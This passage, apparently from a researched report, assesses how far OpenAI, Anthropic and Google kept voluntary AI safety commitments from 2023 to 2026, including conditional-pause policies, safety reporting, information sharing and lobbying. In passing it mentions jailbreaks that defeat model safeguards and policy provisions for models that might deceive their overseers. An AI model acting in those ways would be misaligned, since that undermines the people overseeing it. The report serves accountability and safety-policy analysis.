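5. Give people a way to tell when sound or images came from AI.
6. Publish reports on each major new model, including the results of safety tests.
7. Do research on social harms such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the promises are much firmer than others. The companies "commit to publish reports" on new models, and anyone can see whether a report exists, but they promised only to "work toward" sharing information.

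Commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier, so when the companies signed, those commitments did not apply to any model already on sale. Stronger models were on the way, and by the end of 2024 all three companies were selling models that qualified, so the limit was less evasive than it sounds.

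A worse flaw was that the text gave nobody the job of checking compliance, set no dates, and did not require the companies to report what they had done. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the commitments.

Two of the eight commitments concern incident response. In the first, on information sharing, the companies promised to set up or join a forum for safety standards. The White House said this forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new dangers and attempts to get round safeguards, but the companies did not promise to tell the other members anything. In the second, on outside reporting, each company promised to offer bounties or prizes to people who responsibly disclosed weaknesses, or to extend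 an existing bug bounty programme to its AI systems.

Neither commitment clearly required a company to tell anyone about its own accidents. The 2023 text does not distinguish incident reporting from information sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* later did. Incident reporting typically goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after something has gone wrong, and is separate from containing the problem. A company whose model did something dangerous in July 2023 could have fixed the fault without telling anyone and still argued that it had kept all eight commitments.

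### What the Frontier Model Forum was for

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that could serve as the forum they had just promised to join. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), listed three priorities for the coming year: identifying good safety practices, supporting research (starting with a shared library of tests), and establishing "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about risks among companies, governments and others.

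Amodei said in the announcement that the Forum would "play a vital role" in coordinating best practices and sharing research. Kent Walker gave Google's statement, as he could speak for the company's policy in a way Hassabis could not.

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, about 20 months after the July 2023 promises. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum had spent the past year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what the agreement would cover. Some delay is understandable, since rivals who share information have to worry about competition law, and a working method for defeating a model's safeguards is dangerous in itself. Still, the companies had made information sharing a priority for the Forum's first year, and the agreement took most of two years.

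The agreement covers three types of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that its members had shared information of all three types, and that this had helped them make their models safer. Outsiders cannot verify this, and the industry funds the Forum.

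The Frontier Model Forum had made less progress with governments. As late as May 2026, it described government briefings as something a developer might do voluntarily, perhaps informally, on mutually agreed terms (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that June that it had six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, so a warning about a new attack would not automatically reach them. On the report's scale, the promise of a sharing mechanism is partly kept, because one exists among the companies, but it came late and the arrangement with governments remains loose.

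### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept the commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text, and applies them to all 16 companies. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

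They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or journalism. For indicators about a particular model, they used each company's flagship. For OpenAI that was o1 and for Anthropic the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from the second half of 2024. For Google they used Gemini 1.0, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, so Google's score describes an older model than its rivals' scores do.

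The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of 30 indicators (83.3%). Anthropic met 24 (80.0%) and Google 23 (76.7%), while Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The table shows how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did on each commitment.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 53% |
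| Model-weight security | 67% | 67% | 33% | 17% or 23% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reports | 71% | 100% | 86% | 64% |
| Research on social harms | 75% | 50% | 100% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 35% |

Model-weight security was the companies' worst result on either of the researchers' two counts. The headline result is an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, while the detailed tables give 23%, with ten at zero. The figures differ because the researchers treated Palantir inconsistently. They gave it zero in the headline result but full marks by default in the detailed tables, because it does not build frontier models.

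The information-sharing commitment illustrates how the scoring worked. Wang and colleagues split it into four indicators:

- Does the company share non-public safety information with other companies? Nine of the 16 earned the point, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earned it by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum.
- Does it share such information with government through a lasting arrangement? Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to new models before and after release. Google mentioned conferences and other meetings, but the researchers could not tell whether it shared anything there that was not already public.
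- Does it belong to a forum for safety standards? All 16 did, through a consortium run by the same institute.
- Does that forum circulate sensitive information about risks? Seven companies earned this point, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum again.

The researchers gave Google three points out of four, and OpenAI and Anthropic all four. Each company got two of its points for belonging to the Forum. The scoring stopped at the end of 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement to share this kind of information. They may well have shared some informally before then, but the Forum had not yet finished setting up the sharing it was supposed to do.

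The differences between the three companies' scores are too small to support strong conclusions. For example, the White House text on outside reporting let a company either create a bounty or extend an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators. Google had extended its existing programme to cover attacks on generative AI, which is all the promise required, but received only half the points. If the two indicators are merged, Google and Anthropic tie at 23 out of 29. Anthropic also received four points by default for labelling AI-generated sound and images, because it made no models that produced either.

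The broader pattern is more reliable. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Neither gap shows that joining or signing early made a company behave better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the early signatories' business, and large AI developers can be expected to have more red teams and safety reports than Salesforce. Every company earned the point for describing what its models could do, which companies would have done anyway to sell them.

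### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had done what it was being scored on. The company may not have done it, or may have done it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything about how they were complying.

This matters most for model-weight security. Google scored zero for having a programme to detect insider threats to Gemini, yet it would be strange if a company of its size and experience with espionage had none. Publishing detailed security measures could also help someone steal the weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to meet it. Anthropic had disclosed an insider-risk programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft had described how they restricted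 access. Other companies could presumably disclose as much without helping thieves.

Some zeros reflect a strict standard. Anthropic scored 0% for helping with society's greatest challenges. The researchers did not count its free courses on using Claude, for instance, because Anthropic had not aimed them at students or workers in general. A company can also earn a point too easily. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers chose to reward a constructive step even where a company's other conduct contradicted it.

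OpenAI's 83% therefore means that it had published acceptable evidence for 25 of the 30 items, not that it kept 83% of its promises. Nobody seems to have repeated the assessment in 2026, although all three companies have since released many models and changed their safety policies. Anthropic has made a repeat easier by publishing a page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that the other companies do the same.

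A score of this kind cannot settle two disputes. One is about an OpenAI promise that was not among the eight, and the best evidence on it comes from journalism. The other is about a Google model released after the scoring ended.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, a few weeks before it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's task was to find, within four years, a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mainly time on specialised chips, and AI companies never have enough of it. Using a fifth of that compute for safety research instead of products would have been a credible sign that OpenAI took the work seriously.

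OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after both leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's quarterly budgets gave it a much smaller share, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

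These sources were anonymous, and they were not neutral, because their employer had refused their requests. They also disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman and lost his influence, while another said it had existed from the start. But they agreed on the central fact, and Leike's complaint on the record supports them. A *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026 apparently found that the actual share was 1–2% of compute. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) identifies the reporters, and daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary, gives the figure.

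OpenAI's best defence is that it never set a schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. Even the *New Yorker*'s figure would have been consistent with the last of these schedules.

Waiting would also have made the promise much easier to keep, because 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount. As an invented example, if the company had 100 units then and tripled its supply every year, the 20 units it pledged would be less than 1% of its 2,700 units three years later. A team trying to learn how to control ever larger models would have found those 20 units far more useful at the beginning.

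Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike at the time by thanking him and arguing for a different kind of safety work, with rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building and less emphasis on theories about future ones. This does not explain what happened to the 20%, although it is a reasonable view of research and testing also uses compute.

In July 2024, U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was upholding it. On 1 August Altman posted that "as we said last july", OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reported.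 He gave no figures for what it had allocated so far.

Altman's broader version is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which dedicated the compute to a new team's work. It is also easier to satisfy, because a company can count many things as safety work, including the filters on its ordinary products. Altman did promise more in one respect, because he left out "to date", and a fifth of all OpenAI's current compute would be an enormous amount. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either version without a definition of safety work and a published compute total.

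If the pledge was to the Superalignment team, OpenAI broke it by closing the team without delivering the compute. OpenAI said only afterwards that the pledge covered safety work in general, which was too late to count as an open revision. It is too early to judge whether OpenAI has kept that broader promise, because the four years run until July 2027.

### Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

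On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a safety report. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said in early April that Google had run safety tests and would publish the results when the model left its "experimental" stage. When she said this, Google had already opened the model to all users of the free Gemini app.

The first model card, a document describing a model and its limits, appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It contained so little about dangerous capabilities that outside experts complained they could not judge the model's safety from it. On 28 April Google added a fuller account of its tests, in which the model showed significant improvement in areas such as hacking but stayed below the danger levels in Google's safety policy.

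That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it and other companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say which outside bodies had tested the model. They also rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse. They asked Google to treat any model the public could use as deployed and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable.

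A Google spokesperson quoted in *TIME* answered that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. Google named several of them, including Britain's AI Security Institute, but confirmed that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it publicly. Testing at that stage can still find problems, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

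In the July 2023 White House commitments, Google promised to publish a report on every significant new public release within scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more capable than the models of July 2023, and the text made no exception for experimental releases. The text also set no deadline, so Google can say that its report, published five weeks after the release, was not late. But the White House wanted users to understand the systems they were using, and millions of people had already been using this one for weeks. Google partly kept the promise. Hassabis still ran Google DeepMind, so the delay was also his responsibility. By Google's account, it tested the model before release but was slow to publish the results, which is a narrower failure than the habit of releasing first and fixing later that he had criticised in 2023.

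OpenAI conceded less in a similar case that April. It released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it would not publish one because the model was not a frontier model. That was a fair description by the standards of 2025, but the White House commitments covered models more capable than the frontier of July 2023, and GPT-4.1 was plainly better than GPT-4.

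## Promises to pause in company safety policies, 2023 to 2026

In the White House commitments of July 2023, the companies promised to test their models and publish the results, but they did not commit to any specific action if the results were alarming. Two months later, Anthropic addressed this by promising to pause under certain conditions, and OpenAI and Google followed with their own policies. All three later revised their policies to account for rivals that might be less careful.

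### How a conditional pause works

A company that makes a promise to pause names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. It then tests for the ability during training and stops if the ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copying the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs:

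- ASL-1 models obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. A chess program is an example.
- ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level.
- ASL-3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone.
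- Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined, but promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Each level required safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model and even a government could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing one, it had to show that leading experts could not get seriously harmful help from the model after trying for dozens of hours on each dangerous subject. If it became able to build stronger models before it could meet these requirements, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

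Stopping at the right moment is hard because a company tests a model only occasionally, and the model may improve a lot between tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give a warning early. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts improvements in technique as well as computing power, and it aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning once it reaches 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before 100, finds nothing, and tests it again just before 400, so it gets the warning while the model is still well short of 600.

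Anthropic also set out what it would do after an alarm:

1. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and carry on training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too sensitive.
3. If the test had been too sensitive, it would write better ones and update the policy before resuming.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
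5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. The July 2026 version of its safety policy does not include that promise.

The obvious weakness was that Anthropic's own staff wrote the tests for its models and decided, at step 3, whether a bad result counted. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI.

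### Amodei's case at Bletchley

Amodei presented the policy to governments at the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he said that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold a year, and that systems that could barely string a sentence together a few years earlier could now pass medical exams. He said this general improvement was predictable, but nobody could predict when a model would pick up a particular dangerous skill, so developers had to keep testing for such skills and decide beforehand what to do when they found one. He described policies like Anthropic's as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

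This was his alternative to the general pause he had dismissed a few weeks earlier. A conditional pause stops one company when it has evidence of danger, whereas a general pause stops everyone on a certain date, whatever their models can do. A conditional pause also has a natural end, which answers Altman's question to the Senate about what everyone would do after six months. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who later led the writing of version 3 of Anthropic's policy, argued that people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree to stop if certain signs appeared. He hoped this wider agreement would lead to regulation.

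In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that welcomed the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its safety policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

### OpenAI, Google and the Seoul promise

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously. It would release a model only if the model was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI, too, promised to stop developing a model if it was still rated critical with safeguards in place.

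Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research, with early-warning tests set below them. If a model set off a warning before safeguards were ready, Google would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests, to make sure the model did not reach a critical level without safeguards. This was weaker than Anthropic's promise, because Google could respond to a warning without stopping anything and still follow its policy.

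Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

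The Seoul text made no exception for a company whose rivals were pressing ahead. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds and could later change them. Their main effect was probably to get more companies to write such policies. By the time of the Paris summit, more than 16 companies had promised to follow safety and security plans, according to Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit*, which welcomed the promises.

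### Exceptions for careless rivals

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies changed their policies to say that their actions might depend on what their rivals did. Anthropic put its version in a footnote, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

| Company | When it may lower its safeguards | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
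| Google, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Judge that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |

These clauses are sometimes justified. If anyone can already download an unguarded model that gives expert help with nerve agents, a second company protects almost nobody by restricting an equally capable one. The justification is much weaker when the rival's model is less capable or still being built. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) handles this better than Anthropic's footnote did, because it requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival has already acted, while the footnote would have allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards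 if a competitor was merely "on track" to pass a threshold.

Even OpenAI's clause ties its standard to that of the least careful developer, since OpenAI must stay more protective than that developer but need not say by how much. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have used its clause. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

OpenAI said it also revised its policy in 2025 because it was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, and because it expected models that could do new scientific work to need safeguards that earlier models had not needed. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying that the dangers did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with them through its rules on political uses of its products. OpenAI still promised that if a model reached the Critical level in hacking, biology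 or AI self-improvement, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for such a model.

Google both loosened and tightened its policy. In February 2025 it added the clause about rivals, explaining that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry applies them. Anthropic made the same argument at greater length a year later. Google's February revision also added a section on models that might deliberately deceive the people overseeing them. That September, Google added a danger level for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some models it used only inside the company.

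### Two changes just before the bill arrived

Anthropic made two smaller changes shortly before the old wording would have required it to do something difficult. Both are listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before training a model of the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and that it would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May, it narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

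Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is plausible, but Anthropic knew how many employees it had when it wrote the stricter standard, and it changed its mind the week before it had to comply. Both changes count as openly revised because Anthropic announced them, though they also show why that classification is less reassuring than it sounds.

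### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It replaced that version with a complete rewrite, version 3, on 24 February 2026. The new version separated the safeguards Anthropic would adopt whatever its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry needed. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide safeguards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

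Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place, and it promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards. But stronger security, of the kind that might stop a hostile government from stealing a model, became a recommendation to the industry. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy Anthropic started with high standards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts with lower standards and raises them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

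Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Its tests had stopped giving clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were out before they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
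- Some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the strongest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued that if it stopped under these conditions, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Pichai and Hassabis gave the same argument for refusing to pause in 2023. Anthropic's 2023 policy had been interesting partly because the company seemed to have rejected that argument, at least for a sufficiently dangerous model.

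Anthropic also argued for flexibility, having always called the policy a living document. It now thought that listing exact controls for future models was "overly rigid", and preferred to ask whether a developer could make a strong argument that its model was safe. This is reasonable, because nobody in 2023 could have written a good list of security controls for the models of 2026. But an outsider can use a list to see when a company has failed, while people can keep disagreeing about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledged that developers might differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and said that outside bodies should eventually be the judges.

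The old policy also gave staff a reason not to find that a model deserved a higher rating, because that could force Anthropic to pause. Version 3 removes some of that pressure and requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, in which it must say when it thinks a model poses serious risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are as bad or worse, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules commit Anthropic to more candour than OpenAI or Google had promised. But Anthropic has also planned for a situation in which it publicly says that the danger is high and continues anyway, which would be very hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

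### Had Anthropic promised to stop?

The most bitter argument over version 3 was about what Anthropic had originally promised. Karnofsky conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. But he said the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

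One critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold the company to it. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Others wrote that they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to stop, and that people had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

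In 2023, Anthropic called its policy unilateral and said in its original announcement that the safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its safeguards fell behind. That year's policy contained only a narrow exception for extreme emergencies, and the broader one about rivals came 13 months later. Karnofsky was consistent, since he had written about escape clauses before he led the rewrite, but his account is too generous as a description of what Anthropic told the public in 2023.

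Like most people, Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, understood Anthropic's original pledge to mean that if the company thought its tools had advanced beyond its ability to control them, "they would stop building them" (*Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, AI Now Institute).

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to favor it. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause under the old policy, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would not honor. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic was largely evaluating its own work. Anthropic's main argument was that only collective action can make AI safe, and they concluded from this that the company should be pushing harder for strong regulation than it was.

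Judging by what Anthropic has published, it openly revised its promise to pause and did not break it. It never announced that a model had reached a level it lacked the safeguards for. But it dropped the promise just as its tests were becoming unable to show that its models were below the next level, which was when the promise would have started to matter.

### What is left of the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay developing or releasing a "highly capable" model in two situations. It uses that term for a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress driven by AI itself. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor close to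 building one can keep the risk contained, but Anthropic can't yet match them.

Neither promise covers a race in which one close competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it is worried about this situation, and it is arguably where a promise to stop would be most useful. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases as well, but that does not commit it to pausing.

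Anthropic has also kept changing its definition of the acceleration. By July 2026, it defined it as a doubling in the rate of progress. In its example, developers normally used three times as much computing power each year and got three times as much out of each unit, an effective ninefold increase. Doubling that rate would mean fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase. Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". That leaves a lot of room for judgement about recursive self-improvement, on which Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend.

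### Whether any company has stopped

Anthropic has held models back, but not because a threshold in its policy required it to. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. The delay, which probably cost the company a great deal, came before any such policy existed. Amodei has also said that he turned down staff who offered to work 72 hours without sleep to finish safety tests so that a model could keep its release date.

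When Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic had them ready and did not have to pause. The policy did some good here, because Anthropic says that having to comply pushed it to build better filters for dangerous questions about weapons, and having safeguards ready on time is better than pausing. In August 2026 the company said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models, provided it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

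Google has announced no pause under its framework. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for hacking. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards while people continued to use the model, as Google's policy allowed.

A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The watchdog said that a model with that level of hacking ability needed safeguards against acting on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI answered that it had meant this requirement only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI's safety framework can be read either way, which is a serious fault in a document meant to settle such questions in advance.

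Six months later, OpenAI had to apply its promise about Critical models. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A separate two-week pause in some training followed a security incident in July. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and that these were now sufficient. It released the model two days later.

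OpenAI has paused some of its work, and delayed a release, because of a threshold in its own policy. It kept its promise not to release a Critical model before it judged the safeguards sufficient. Whether it kept its promise to "halt further development" depends on the date one uses. OpenAI declared Astra Critical only when it also declared the safeguards good enough, so the policy's wording never required it to halt everything. Yet Astra may well have been over the threshold for weeks while some work on it continued. It is fairer to say that OpenAI partly kept this promise, and it deserves credit for acting on a suspicion before it had proof.

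The delay lasted less than four weeks from the first announcement, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached that level. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, nonetheless took the pause as a good sign. She argued that pacing did not mean a delay of fixed length, and that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

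Under OpenAI's existing conditional pause, training continued unless a test found danger. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed instead that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power already use, but OpenAI called that standard "aspirational" and was still writing the rules.

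## Lobbying on AI laws, 2022 to early September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all rewritten their own safety policies. They can't do that with a law, so they have good reason to influence it while legislators are drafting it. A company's requests at that stage, often made in letters it doesn't expect the public to read, are some of the best evidence of what it wants from regulation.

### What OpenAI wanted from the EU AI Act

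The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what people used them for. It banned a few uses, left most alone, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. Providers of high-risk systems would have to keep records, explain how the systems worked and make sure that a person could oversee them. These rules suited a program built for one job but were much harder to apply to a general-purpose system, which might write a poem for one customer and sort job applications for another.

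In 2022, European legislators considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels that June to express concern about this, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained documents from the Commission through freedom of information requests and published the white paper with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, although it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on those customers, not on the companies that built the models.

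The table sets OpenAI's main requests beside what happened to them.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Parliament's version, June 2023 | The law as enacted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Dropped the wording that suggested they were, and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties | Kept a separate set of duties, with more for the most powerful models |
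| Delete an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work | Left the amendment out | Requires labelling instead |
| Exempt uses that only help a person decide, such as drafting job descriptions | Added an exemption close to what OpenAI wanted | Kept an exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision |

Perrigo called Parliament's version the "final text", but negotiators went on changing the law until December 2023. OpenAI's main requests survived those changes too.

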